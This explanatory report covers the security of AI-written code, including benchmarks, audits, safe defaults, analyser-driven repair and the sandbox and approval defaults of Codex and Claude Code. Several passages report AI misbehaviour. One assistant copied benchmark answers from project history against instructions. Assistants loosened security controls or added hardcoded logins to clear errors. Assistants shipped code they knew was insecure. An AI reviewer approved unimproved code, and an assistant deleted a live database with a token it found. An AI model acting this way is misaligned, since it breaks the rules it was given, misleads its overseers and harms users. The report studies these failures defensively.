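Memory makes such scores harder to interpret, because the tasks come from public projects whose repaired code may be in a model's training data. Endor Labs checks for recalled solutions and doesn't count them. *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026) shows that this changes the ranking. Opus 5 would have beaten Fable 5.1 by 46.4% to 41.3% if recalled solutions had counted, but without them it scored 32.4% and Fable 5.1 scored 37.4%. (Endor Labs later gave Fable 5.1's score as 36.9%.) Wu and colleagues found that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes reproduced a project's original code from memory, including its vulnerability.

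Even the best assistant in the Endor Labs test still left a vulnerability in more than half of its working code. Progress comes in jumps, and some weaknesses, such as log injection, have hardly improved in any model family, so projections from recent gains are unreliable. If the best score kept rising as fast as it did between late April and early September, it would reach 100% in about two years. Where a safe default exists, as in Python's token library, much weaker models already avoid the mistake almost every time.

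## Which flaws safe defaults can prevent

A safe default can rule out a flaw completely only if the same rule holds in every program. The authors of a database library can be sure that a customer's name should never become part of an SQL command, whatever the program is for. They have no way of knowing whether a warehouse worker may open a stranger's order. By this test, flaws fall into three groups:

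1. Injection, memory errors and unchecked certificates break rules that hold everywhere, so a library or language can remove them.
2. Missing login checks and exposed databases give access that nobody meant to give. A framework can refuse everyone until the developer grants access, which makes these flaws rarer. But every shop needs some public pages, and the developer may make too much public.
3. Other flaws depend on what the owner wants, such as who may read which record or whether a price may be negative. No general default can settle these questions.

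The more specialised a library is, the more flaws its defaults can prevent. A general database library has to accept a quantity of −3, because a warehouse might record returned goods that way, but a library for shopping carts could refuse it. Tools can also enforce the owner's decision once somebody has written it down. If a database table's definition includes `CHECK (quantity > 0)`, the database rejects any order with a quantity of zero or less, whichever part of the program sends it.

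### One page written in two ways

Suppose the online shop wants a page that shows an order and the delivery note the customer typed. Here it is in Flask, a small Python framework, without Flask's page templates or a database layer:

```python
@app.get("/order")
def show_order():
    user = current_user()
    if user is None:
        abort(401)
    row = db.execute("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE id = ?",
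                     (request.args["order"],)).fetchone()
    if row is None or row["customer_id"] != user.id:
        abort(404)
    return "<p>" + html.escape(row["note"]) + "</p>"
```

This is the same page in Django, a larger framework. The team has turned on `LoginRequiredMiddleware`, which requires a login on every page a developer has not marked as public.

```python
def show_order(request):
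    order = get_object_or_404(Order, id=request.GET["order"],
                              customer=request.user)
    return render(request, "order.html", {"order": order})
```

The page template contains `<p>{{ order.note }}</p>`. Both versions are safe, but the model has to remember much more in Flask:

| Protection | Plain Flask | Django |
|---|---|---|
| Only logged-in customers see the page | Check for a user | Automatic |
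| The order number stays out of the SQL command | Use `?` and pass the number separately | Automatic |
| A script in the note does not run | Call `html.escape` | Automatic |
| Customers see only their own orders | Compare the customer's number | Add `customer=request.user` |

If the model omits any of these steps, the page still looks right to an honest customer. Suppose it includes each step 98% of the time, independently, and the shop has 30 such pages. The chance that all 30 are safe is about 9% in plain Flask, with four steps per page (0.98^120), and about 55% in Django, with one step per page (0.98^30).

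In Django, the model can turn off the three automatic protections only by writing something extra, such as `|safe` after `order.note`, which lets scripts through. A simple search can find `|safe`, but a missing ownership check is much harder to search for.

### Flaws in finished applications

*Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026) gives the fullest count of flaws by type. It appears to be the audit that Jha and colleagues cite. Deng, Fan and Meng searched GitHub for traces of Claude Code and of Lovable, a service that builds applications from plain-language requests. They kept 9,041 projects in which AI had written at least 90% of the code, then randomly selected 200 of the 984 web applications that were live online.

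AI auditors examined each application four times, with two assistants and two sets of security guidance. Another AI agent then tested whether attackers could exploit the reported flaws, and two of the researchers checked the rest by hand. This left 1,186 flaws from 11,150 raw reports, many of which were duplicates. The researchers rated about two-thirds of these flaws high or critical.

| Type of flaw | Flaws | Share of flaws | Applications affected |
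|---|---|---|---|
| Access control | 339 | 28.6% | 64.0% |
| Injection | 199 | 16.8% | 54.0% |
| Login and identity checks | 176 | 14.8% | 51.5% |
| Cryptography | 112 | 9.4% | 36.5% |
| Unsafe configuration | 108 | 9.1% | 36.5% |
| Supply chain, such as outdated libraries | 73 | 6.2% | 28.0% |
| Logging | 64 | 5.4% | 28.5% |
| Insecure design | 62 | 5.2% | 25.0% |
| Other | 53 | 4.5% | |

The categories here don't include memory errors, which the languages used for most of these applications largely prevent. If safe defaults had prevented every injection flaw, 83% of the flaws would have remained.

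Stricter defaults could have prevented some of those too. In one application, the assistant wrote a function that requires a valid key and applied it to a new group of web addresses, but not to 11 older ones, which stayed open to anyone. If the framework had required a key for every address not explicitly exempted, the older ones would have been protected as well.

The security company Tenzai got a very different result for injection. It had five assistants build the same three applications and found 69 flaws in the 15 resulting programs, according to SecurityWeek. In a talk announced for AppSec Day Israel, however, Tenzai reports that it found no exploitable SQL injection or cross-site scripting flaws. The assistants consistently sent database commands and data separately. They often failed to clean up user input, but they used browser-side frameworks properly, and the frameworks' defaults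 kept injected scripts from running.

The gap between the two studies is very unlikely to be due to chance. If each of Tenzai's 15 applications had a 54% chance of containing such a flaw, the probability of finding none would be about 1 in 100,000. The gap may exist partly because Deng and colleagues also count other kinds of injection, such as input that is run as an operating-system command.

Code can also bypass a framework. One audited application put an outside response into the page with `document.write`, a browser function that doesn't neutralise scripts. Almost half of the injection flaws were in browser-side code, although React, one of the most common frameworks in the collection, neutralises text by default. Valletta Software's *Is Your Vibe-Coded App a Security Risk?* describes the same problem with SQL, where a model bypasses the framework's safe method to build a more flexible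 query out of text. A safe default therefore removes a flaw only if the team also bans code that bypasses the default, as Google did to prevent cross-site scripting.

### What assistants add without a reminder

*The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make* (Ong and Vikati, 2026), published by Amplifying, compared frameworks more directly. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.4 built the same web application three times in each of two frameworks, FastAPI and Next.js. The prompts asked for features such as logins and file uploads but did not explain how to secure them. Ong and Vikati ran 33 attacks on each result and concluded that the overall scores mostly reflected the framework.

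Both assistants hashed passwords in every session, according to Daniel Vaughan's *The Security Decisions AI Agents Make* (2026). Most of the students in Naiakshina and colleagues' experiments did not hash passwords unless told to. But neither assistant ever added rate limiting, which slows password guessing by capping how many requests a visitor can make, or security headers, which make a browser apply extra protections.

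Naiakshina and colleagues thought hashing would be hard to build into a framework as a default, but the models here included hashing themselves. The models left out two protections that are much the same on every website, and a framework or hosting platform could turn these on for everyone.

### Databases open to strangers

On many websites, the browser talks only to the site's server, and the server queries the database. Sites built with Lovable often use Supabase, a hosted database service that the browser can contact directly. The database itself then has to control which rows each visitor may read. PostgreSQL, the system on which Supabase runs, does this through row-level security:

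```sql
ALTER TABLE orders ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;

CREATE POLICY own_orders ON orders FOR SELECT
  USING (customer_id = auth.uid());
```

The first command turns the protection on, so ordinary users get no rows unless a policy allows it. The second lets logged-in customers read their own orders. PostgreSQL itself leaves the protection off by default, which means anyone with permission to read the table can read all of it.

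Many Lovable sites lacked adequate data-access policies, so attackers could read users' data without logging in. A public vulnerability record from 2025, cited by Deng and colleagues, rates the problem's severity at 9.3 out of 10.

If every new table had row-level security from the start, a missing policy would produce an empty page instead of a leak. The developer would notice an empty page at once, but a leak can go unnoticed for months. This is the main advantage of denying access by default, and it holds even if the model has no information about the application.

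The developer or the assistant still has to fix the empty page, and the quickest fix is a `USING (true)` policy, which lets everyone read every row. That is fine for a product catalogue, but on an orders table it exposes every customer's orders. Nothing in the database distinguishes the two kinds of table unless somebody has labelled them.

### Browser extensions that trust any sender

The Chrome extensions in *When AI Takes the Wheel* had a similar weakness. Chrome separates an extension's background script, which can have access to cookies and browsing history, from web pages and from the parts of the extension that run inside them. These parts communicate by sending messages, and the extension's developer decides which messages the background script acts on.

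The researchers wrote 140 descriptions based on extensions with known flaws and gave each one to nine models 12 times. A static analysis tool then looked for dangerous flows of data. Depending on the model, 18% to 50% of the descriptions led to at least one vulnerable extension. Based on the study's counts, about 7% to 17% of the individual extensions had a flaw. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the researchers did not test whether anyone could exploit the flaws.

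Only 54 of the 1,641 vulnerable extensions let an outsider run code. Far more of them exposed cookies, history or other stored data. For example, GPT-4o wrote an extension for the US patent office's website that sent the user's login cookie to any outside program that requested it, although the system prompt included an instruction to make sure the extension worked securely.

Chrome's defaults cover part of this problem. A web page can contact the background script directly only if the extension's author has listed that page, but other extensions can do so unless the author restricts them. Requiring a list for extensions too would close one route, but the author would still have to decide which pages and extensions to list.

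### Rules that only the owner can set

Of the five assistants Tenzai tested, all but Codex built an online shop that accepted a negative quantity, according to Digital Today. An order for −3 shirts has a negative total, so the shop may end up paying the customer. Holmes and McLaughlin report in *Anthropic and OpenAI’s Coding Tools Produce Websites with Security Flaws* that attackers could trick some of the sites into sending them money.

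In another test, by the company DryRun Security, three assistants built two applications each. DryRun's chief executive told Help Net Security that the assistants often left out security components or made mistakes in the login logic. Both companies sell security products, but their findings agree with the audit by Deng and colleagues, which found many access and login flaws.

A model can often guess such rules, because most shops would reject an order for a negative number of shirts. Deng and colleagues tested what makes a model more likely to guess them. They took 70 of the flaws from their audit, restored each project to its state before the flaw, and asked for the same feature again. Each version of the test had three attempts per flaw.

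| Version | Runs in which the flaw returned |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra, a mid-range model, with a short prompt | 25.7% |
| The same, with "ready for production" added | 11.0% |
| The same, with written security guidance for the assistant | 11.9% |
| The same, with an instruction to review its changes | 23.8% |
| The same, with a detailed technical prompt | 45.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, a stronger model, with the short prompt | 26.2% |

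The phrase "ready for production" helped most with security rules that the request had left out, such as checking permissions on the server. Flaws of this kind appeared in 6.1% of runs instead of 24.2%. The detailed prompt made the results worse, apparently because the assistant followed the specification too literally and used less judgement. An owner who tries to spell everything out may therefore get worse code, unless the specification also covers who is allowed to do what.

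A prompt cannot supply a decision that the owner has not made. For example, the owner has to decide whether warehouse workers may see customers' addresses, and the most useful thing a model can do is ask. The team can then put the answer in a database policy, which still applies when another assistant rewrites the page.

### When an assistant writes the protection itself

AI assistants increasingly write the code behind safe defaults too. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes such work in SusVibes, the benchmark used for the Endor Labs scores. In its 186 tasks, an assistant rewrites features that human developers first got wrong and later fixed. The tasks cover 79 types of weakness, compared with 13 in BaxBench.

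One of these features was Django's own function for checking a password. When an account has no usable password, the repaired version runs a dummy check so that the response takes about as long as usual. Claude 4 Sonnet's version worked but returned immediately in that case, so an attacker could have measured response times to find out which usernames exist. If Django's maintainers had accepted this version, every site that relied on the function would have had the flaw.

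In the best of the 12 combinations of model and assistant program, 57.0% of the solutions worked, but only 11.8% both worked and were secure. Telling the model exactly which weakness to avoid raised the secure share only to 15.1%. Newer models do much better on these tasks, as the Endor Labs results show. Code that many programs depend on should still be reviewed far more carefully than a single shop's order page.

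The benchmark itself had an unsafe default. The assistant could read each project's history, including the original fix, and the only safeguard was an instruction not to. *Is AI Coding Safe?* (Compagna, 2026) reports that one assistant with Claude Opus 4.6 took the answer from the history in 163 of 200 tasks. Endor Labs strengthened the instruction, but assistants kept reading the history, so the company began to detect and exclude such solutions.

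### How often assistants switch protections off

Developers often disabled certificate checks to get rid of an error, and assistants weaken protections for the same reason. Deng and colleagues traced 100 of the 1,186 flaws they studied (8.4%) to repairs that removed an error by loosening a security control. They rated 77 of these high or critical in severity. In one case, a Supabase login kept failing, so the assistant added a second login with a fixed user name and password written into the code.

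When the researchers used the short prompt to repeat nine of these repairs three times each, the flaw returned in 13 of 27 runs (48%), the highest rate for any cause of flaws. Asking for code "ready for production" or adding the security guidance reduced the rate to 7 of 27.

These numbers do not measure how often assistants disable protections in everyday work, because the sample is small and the researchers chose situations in which an assistant had already done so once. The flaws include both opt-outs from a framework's defaults and weakened checks that developers had written themselves.

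Across all versions of the experiment, the flaw returned in 434 runs. In 90 of them, the assistant had explicitly acknowledged the risk but still delivered the insecure code, often with a warning or a comment instead of a fix. A warning may help an experienced developer, but many people who build applications this way cannot judge it. Deng and colleagues recommend that an unresolved risk stop the assistant from finishing the task.

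How well tools can block an opt-out from a safe default depends on whether the opt-out has legitimate uses. A build check can reject `verify=False`, which turns off certificate checks, because finished software almost never needs it. It cannot reject every `USING (true)`, because some tables should be public, but it could require a person to approve each one, much as Google's security experts approve exceptions to Safe Coding. Deng and colleagues do not count disabled certificate checks separately, and Stenberg's searches of GitHub did not distinguish AI-written code from other code, so neither source shows how often AI-written code disables these checks.

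The table matches each type of flaw with the safeguard best placed to stop it.

| Flaw | Best-placed safeguard | What the model or a person still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| SQL injection and cross-site scripting | Library or framework, with a ban on ways around it | Judge the exceptions |
| Memory errors | Memory-safe language | Review `unsafe` code |
| Unchecked certificates | TLS library, with a build check for opt-outs | Set up certificates for test servers |
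| No rate limiting or security headers | Framework or hosting platform | Adjust the limits |
| Missing login check | Framework that requires a login everywhere | Choose the public pages |
| Exposed database table | Row-level security on every new table | Write and review the policies |
| Customers reading each other's orders | Database policy, once the owner has set the rule | Ask who may read what |
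| Negative quantity or price | Database constraint, once the owner has set the rule | Notice that a limit is necessary |
| Flaw in the protective code itself | Expert review and security tests | Think of the attack |

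## Whether linters, analysers and AI reviewers catch the remaining flaws

Safe defaults leave some flaws, such as those that depend on the owner's rules, and an assistant may also bypass the defaults. Before the code goes into use, a team can look for the remaining flaws with a linter, a more thorough static analyser or an AI reviewer.

### One function and three ways to check it

Suppose the online shop lets suppliers upload their product pictures packed into a single archive file:

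```python
@app.post("/pictures")
def add_pictures():
    supplier = int(request.form["supplier"])
    with tarfile.open(fileobj=request.files["archive"]) as tar:
        tar.extractall(f"/srv/pictures/{supplier}")
    return "Saved"
```

This function has two flaws. First, an archive can contain a file named `../../app/login.py`, where each `..` means "one folder up". Before version 3.14, Python by default wrote such a file outside the picture folder, where it might replace the shop's login page. Second, the supplier's number comes from the form, so supplier 17 can enter 18 and overwrite a competitor's pictures.

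A pattern-matching linter searches for particular pieces of code. With a rule against `extractall`, it flags this function almost instantly, but it also flags harmless uses, such as unpacking an archive that the shop made itself. If the code unpacked the files one by one with `extract`, the linter would miss the flaw unless it had a rule for that too.

A data-flow analyser, such as GitHub's CodeQL, traces values through the program. Its rules list the places where outside data enters and the operations where such data could do damage. Here the archive goes from `request.files` to `extractall`, so the analyser reports a flaw. It can avoid flagging the shop's own archives, because no outside data reaches them. But it may fail to trace an uploaded archive if the website only saves it and a separate program unpacks it overnight.

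Neither tool is likely to find the second flaw, because no general rule forbids a number in a folder name. An AI reviewer might find it, since the rest of the project may suggest that suppliers should change only their own pictures. But the reviewer has to work out from the code what the program would do, and it often gets this wrong. In *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*, GPT-5.2 judged security correctly 61% of the time from source code and 88% of the time from a record of what a program had done under attack.

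### How many alarms are false

Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, of which 500 are flawed. A tool finds 60% of the flaws and wrongly flags 10% of the sound functions. That gives 300 real alarms and 950 false ones, so only 24% of the 1,250 alarms are real. At ten minutes each, one person would need about five weeks to check them all, and the 200 flaws the tool missed would remain.

The table shows what happens when one of these assumptions changes.

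| Assumption | Real alarms | False alarms | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 300 | 950 | 24% |
| The tool finds 90% of flaws | 450 | 950 | 32% |
| It wrongly flags only 1% of sound functions | 300 | 95 | 76% |
| Only 250 functions are flawed | 150 | 975 | 13% |

Reducing false alarms helps the person who reads the alarms much more than raising the detection rate does. The last row also means that a tool becomes more tiresome to use as models and libraries improve, because it finds fewer flaws but raises just as many false alarms. A team can reasonably let a precise rule, such as one against `verify=False`, stop the build, but a rule that is wrong three times out of four can only be advisory, and developers may soon ignore it.

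### Warnings to developers

*Developers Deserve Security Warnings, Too* (Gorski, Lo Iacono and colleagues, 2018) tested precise warnings by adding them to PyCrypto, the Python library that did badly on security in the experiment by Acar and colleagues. When a program used an obsolete cipher or ECB mode, the library printed a message that pointed to the line, explained the risk and offered secure code to copy. It warned only about choices that are always weak, so false alarms were not a concern.

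The researchers asked 53 Python developers to encrypt a text and to create and store a key, using either the ordinary library or the one with warnings. They report that 73% of the participants who received advice fixed their code, meaning 8 of the 11 solutions that triggered a warning. With the ordinary library, 22 solutions contained mistakes that the warnings would have covered, and only one of these solutions ended up secure.

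That difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the 73% is only a rough estimate. Five more people saw a warning and then left the study, and counting them as failures would lower the rate to about half. The warnings also covered only half of the insecure solutions in their group, and did not cover constant starting values, for example. A single session can't show whether developers would still read the messages after seeing them every week.

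CogniCrypt, an add-on for the Java programming tool Eclipse, has an analyser that checks the code each time the developer saves a file. It also has a generator that writes cryptographic code based on the developer's answers to a few questions about the task. In *Securing Your Crypto-API Usage Through Tool Support*, Krüger, Reif and colleagues had 24 graduate students with Java experience do one task with CogniCrypt and another without it.

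| Task | Running code with CogniCrypt | Running code without it |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt a file | 12 of 13 | 6 of 11 |
| Send a message over TLS | 10 of 11 | 2 of 13 |

The code written with CogniCrypt was also more secure. Among the file encryption programs that ran, 8 of the 12 written with the tool met every security criterion, compared with 1 of the 6 written without it. These results somewhat overstate the tool's benefit, because the researchers left out eight other students who never used either of its features.

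The CogniCrypt trial is better evidence for ready-made safe code than for warnings. Participants mostly praised the tool's code generator, but the analyser confused some of them with false alarms about code the generator had produced.

### Sending the findings back to the model

An assistant can work through all 1,250 alarms, but it may also make needless changes to the 950 functions that were sound. In *Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws*, Yan, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) tested how well eight models repair their own code. They had each model write Python programs, scanned the programs with CodeQL and gave the model the findings so that it could try again.

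On a set of 121 tasks, the share of GPT-4o's programs with at least one detected flaw fell from 41.3% to 13.2%. For five of the eight models, the share did not change. Llama 3.1 was one of those five, and its share rose from 40.5% to 51.4% when it had to explain each finding first.

One of their examples is an archive flaw like the shop's. Given only CodeQL's message, the model's fix tidied each file name and removed any slash at the start, which does not block `../../app/login.py`. When the model was also given an explanation written by GPT-4o, its fix checked each file's destination and stopped if the file would land outside the permitted folder. But on tasks that tended to produce several flaws at once, CodeQL's messages alone worked slightly better on average.

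The models in this study are old, and CodeQL both supplied the findings and checked the repairs. Yan and colleagues also did not test whether the repaired programs still worked. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* avoids the last two problems by using hidden tests of function and security. GPT-5.4-mini wrote small programs and revised them over five rounds with one of four kinds of feedback. The table compares, in percentage points, the change in the share of programs that counted as secure under the feedback with the change in the share that passed the hidden tests.

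| Feedback | Change according to the feedback | Change on hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL's findings | +5.0 | +6.7 |
| An AI reviewer reading the source code | +16.0 | 0 |
| Security tests written by an AI attacker | +11.8 | −1.7 |
| Attacks run against the program, with a separate check of what happened | +33.3 | +25.2 |

The AI reviewer approved more and more programs even though they were no better than before. A team relying on such a reviewer would have believed its code was improving.

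The attacks in the last row come from a system called FALCON. For the shop's picture function, a model might write a script that uploads an archive containing `../../test.txt`. FALCON runs the script in a sandbox and records what the program does. It then uses fixed rules, and a model in unclear cases, to check whether the program broke a security requirement, here by creating a file outside the picture folder. FALCON discards scripts that do the damage themselves instead of through the code under test.

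FALCON's gains were much smaller in larger projects. On SusVibes, it raised the share of secure solutions by 3 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model. With GPT-5.4, the share rose from 20.3% to 25.3%. The share of working solutions also rose slightly.

*Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) raises another doubt about repair loops. Each round uses another call to the model, so a fair comparison is to ask the model the same number of times and keep the answer that scores best, partly on an analyser's count of problems. Sending the analyser's findings back to the model beat this simpler method only on the analyser's count. An analyser may therefore be as useful for choosing between several versions as for guiding repairs.

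The loop also cut the share of correct programs on HumanEval+, a set of small programming tasks, by up to 9.94 percentage points. Kadam found no clear loss on contest problems that appeared after the models' training, so much of the drop may be specific to HumanEval+, whose tasks the models had probably seen in training.

### Repairs that leave or add flaws

*SecProbe* (2026) describes coding agents that repaired a flaw in one operation but overlooked the same flaw in others. In the shop, an assistant might fix the picture page and forget another page that unpacks archives. The agent's own tests can miss the remaining flaw if an unrelated check rejects the test input.

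Agents also add new flaws. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) examines failures in which an agent's code passed the checks but was insecure. In 41 of these failures (24.1%), the agent introduced a vulnerability that was not in the original code. This figure does not show how often an agent's changes go wrong overall.

An analyser can even make such changes look safer than they are. In *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (2026), GPT-5-Nano revised programs repeatedly, and in one version of the experiment the revisions had to pass Semgrep, a pattern-matching tool. Semgrep found no deterioration, but an AI reviewer found weakened defences in 20.8% of cases, compared with 12.5% without the Semgrep check. These rates are less reliable than test results because they depend on a model's judgement. In one clear example, the user asked for simpler code and the model deleted a function that validated users'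 input. Neither Semgrep nor CodeQL reported a new vulnerability, because the program still sent commands and data to the database separately.

*Detect Repair Verify for Securing LLM Generated Code* (2026) found that repeated repair works best when the report of a flaw gives its exact location and the change stays small. After a vague report, the model tends to edit several files and then spends later rounds undoing the side effects.

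### Livshits's objection

Livshits (2026), in *LLMs + Security = Trouble*, argues that checking AI-written code with more AI cannot make it secure. His argument runs as follows:

1. A large program can run in far more ways than anyone can examine.
2. The flaws that matter most often lie on rare paths, such as the handling of an error or an oddly formed file.
3. A defender has limited time and money, so any check will skip many of these paths.
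4. When a check finds nothing, it may simply not have reached the flaw.
5. An attacker with a better model, more computing power or a useful hunch can search where the defender did not.

If one random input in a million triggers a flaw, 100,000 random tests have about a 90% chance of missing it (0.999999^100000). Attackers also gain an advantage over time, because code that withstands today's models may not withstand next year's.

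Livshits is also sceptical of tools that need a person's help to prove code correct. One such tool, Astrogator, confirmed 83% of the correct programs in a test and identified 92% of the incorrect ones, which leaves some cases for the developer to settle. People who program by describing what they want in plain language tend to accept whatever the assistant proposes, so he expects them to be the least reliable part of the process. He would instead enforce hard rules while the model writes the code.

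### Constrained decoding

One way to enforce such rules is constrained decoding. A model usually writes code one word or word fragment at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible continuation, and the surrounding program picks one. Constrained decoding sets the probability of forbidden continuations to zero and scales up the rest so that they again add up to 1. Suppose the model has written `requests.get(url, verify=` and a rule forbids `False`:

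| Next word | Model's probability | Probability under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| `False` | 0.6 | 0 |
| `True` | 0.3 | 0.75 |
| `ca_file`, a list of trusted authorities | 0.1 | 0.25 |

The model cannot write `False` here, however likely it was to do so. Steering and fine-tuning only make the mistake less probable.

But a rule about single words misses the same flaws as a linter, because the model could still write `check = False` on one line and `verify=check` on the next. A broader rule has to work on unfinished code. If a half-written page inserts a customer's name into HTML, the model may still neutralise the name further down, so it is too early to reject the page.

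For this reason, Livshits favours diffusion models, which draft a whole piece of code and refine it over several passes. A system could then apply its rules to complete functions, for example by inserting code that checks a list position before the program reads from it. He points to a collection of past security fixes where most changes were one or two lines long. Such fixes suit memory errors, cross-site scripting and the first flaw in the shop's picture function. They do not help with the second flaw, because it depends on the shop's own rules.

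Livshits presents this as a promising direction, not a finished method. The online shop also can't change how a commercial assistant generates text, but it can get much the same guarantee today by banning risky functions at compile time.

### AI searches and the PHP emergency

Livshits accepts that AI can find serious flaws, but his argument depends on whether it can find enough of the rare ones. The calculation based on random tests is too pessimistic about this, because a model can read the code and work out which input would trigger a flaw.

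In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026), agents audited an AI-written shell, a program that runs typed commands. They looked for suspicious code, inferred how to reach it and built inputs to do so, using analysers and debuggers to confirm the result. For instance, they found that a syntax error in input containing a null byte made the shell skip a clean-up step and process the same input forever. They also repaired many of the defects, and the workflow checked that the repairs had not broken anything.

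PHP, which runs about 70% of websites, was a much bigger test. On 21 October 2026, its maintainers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, together called PHP2Shell. *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that the flaws had been there for more than a decade. OpenAI says that AI found them before attackers did, according to *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026).

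Whittaker gives people more of the credit. In his account, researchers found several worrying bugs in 2024, but nobody fixed them because they seemed impossible to exploit. In 2026 a team at the security company Calif developed working attacks with help from AI. Calif's *MAD Bugs* describes an earlier project in which the company paired AI models with human experts and found a PHP flaw that had survived for 21 years.

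These discoveries count against the idea that AI checkers cannot find rare flaws, since people had had many years to find these. But they also support Livshits's warning about time, because bugs that looked harmless in 2024 had become dangerous by 2026. The search did not show that PHP was safe either, as researchers reported another related flaw within days (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug*).

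Finding a flaw first also gives defenders only a short lead. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that attackers first tried to exploit the flaws on 17 October, four days before the fixes were released, and that mass activity began shortly after the release. Many servers were running outdated versions of PHP.

The searches also had advantages that an ordinary project lacks, since experts worked with strong models on one of the most widely used programs in the world. The online shop can run an AI reviewer on each pull request, but it has nobody to judge whether a strange bug in its picture page is exploitable.

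A hard rule would have made such a search for the 21-year-old flaw unnecessary. PHP used memory it had already released. Rust normally prevents this mistake, but PHP itself is written mostly in C.

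## When the assistant acts: sandboxes, permissions and the model's judgement

A team can spend days checking code before customers use it, but a command takes effect as soon as the assistant runs it, so any safeguard has to be in place beforehand. A sandbox can make it impossible for the command to do damage. Where it doesn't, a person or a second model can approve each risky step, or the team can trust the assistant's own judgement.

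### How a sandbox works

Suppose a prompt injection gets the online shop's assistant to run a command that sends the project's passwords to a stranger's server. In a sandbox, the operating system controls whether that command works. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code applies the same restrictions to every program that a command starts, so a test script or package installer gets no extra access.

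A typical sandbox has four parts:

1. Commands can change files in the project folder and a temporary folder, and nowhere else.
2. Network traffic goes through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that passes on requests only to approved addresses.
3. Passwords and access tokens stay outside the sandbox.
4. For anything beyond these limits, the assistant needs approval.

The command to send the passwords fails because the stranger's server is not on the list. If the passwords were never in the sandbox, there is nothing to send. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* points out that these protections work whether the command results from a careless user, a model's mistake or an attacker.

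A sandbox's limits on file and network access depend on each other. With an open network, a command could send out any file it can read. With open file access, it could change a program that later runs outside the sandbox, where the network rules no longer apply.

A sandbox would probably have prevented the PocketOS accident, in which an assistant found an access token on the user's machine and used it to delete the company's live database. The sandbox could have stopped the assistant from reading the token, or from reaching the hosting platform if the platform was not on the list of allowed addresses.

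A sandboxed assistant can still do harm. Anthropic warns that data the assistant can read could leak through any approved address. An assistant that may edit the project can also damage it. A sandbox does not check the code the assistant writes, so it would not stop a login page with an SQL injection flaw. Researchers have also found weaknesses in the sandboxes themselves.

### The defaults in Codex and Claude Code

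OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes how Codex worked in mid-2026. On a developer's own machine, the sandbox is on and network access is off. If the project folder is under version control, which makes edits easy to undo, Codex recommends letting the assistant change files there without asking. Otherwise it recommends read-only access. Even in an editable folder, the version history and Codex's settings are read-only, so the assistant cannot loosen its own restrictions there.

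Claude Code has a similar sandbox, but the user has to turn it on. Without it, a shell command the user approves can write anywhere the user can, according to Anthropic. The sandbox covers only shell commands, and Claude Code's own file tools run outside it.

Claude Code instead relies by default on a classifier, a model that reviews the assistant's actions and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the project. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced this default for new sessions on most individual and team plans from 14 August. After three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

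| | Codex on the developer's machine | Codex in the cloud | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | On | On, in a container that OpenAI runs | Off until the user turns it on |
| Network for commands | Off | Off once the assistant starts work | With the sandbox, approved addresses only |
| Who approves exceptions | The user | The team, in its settings | A classifier on most plans |

Codex is therefore closer to secure by default, because its hard limits stay in place unless a developer deliberately removes them. Claude Code's sandbox is more like the Spring framework's password tool, which did not help students who never looked for it.

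Codex has a trap of its own, however. Suppose the shop's developer needs the network to download packages and adds these lines to the settings:

```toml
[sandbox_workspace_write]
network_access = true
```

This opens the whole internet to the assistant's commands. To limit them to certain addresses, the developer also has to turn on the proxy:

```toml
[features.network_proxy]
enabled = true
domains = { "packages.example" = "allow" }
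```

If the proxy is on and there is no list, commands can't reach any outside address, which is the safer way to handle a missing list. It would be safer still if the first setting also turned the proxy on. Codex also has an option called `--dangerously-bypass-approvals-and-sandbox`. Its short form, `--yolo`, is easier to type but leaves out the warning in the full name.

OpenAI is stricter with its own engineers. Its company-wide settings require Codex to stay in the sandbox. Codex can connect to destinations OpenAI expects, but needs approval for unfamiliar ones.

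Anthropic chose a stricter boundary for Claude Cowork, its assistant for general office work. Commands run in a virtual machine, a separate computer simulated on the user's own, and can access only the folders the user has shared. Anthropic reasoned that it could not expect office workers to judge whether a shell command is safe.

### How readily people approve

Judging shell commands is hard for developers too, mainly because there are so many. Claude Code originally asked before every command and every change to a file. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of these requests and paid less attention as they received more of them. The sandbox cut requests by 84%, since a command that can do little damage doesn't need approval.

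By August 2026, Claude Code users were approving 97% of permission requests. They rejected 39% of the plans it showed them before starting work, so they do object when a decision seems worth their time. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. Almost half of command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, and many of these rules covered every Python program, which is practically the same as allowing everything. Auto mode ignores rules that broad.

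A high approval rate is not necessarily a sign of carelessness, because most requests are harmless. Codex now also has an optional reviewer, which Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) describe in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* as a separate agent that replaces the user in approving or rejecting actions at the sandbox boundary. OpenAI reports that the reviewer approves around 99% of the actions it reviews and that sessions using it stop for a human about 200 times less often.

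A better test is to plant a dangerous request and see who notices. Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid software testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one.

| | Dangerous commands blocked |
|---|---|
| Testers | 143 of 1,053 (13.6%) |
| Auto mode's classifier | 937 of 1,053 (89%) |

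The testers blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% once they had answered 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate did not change.

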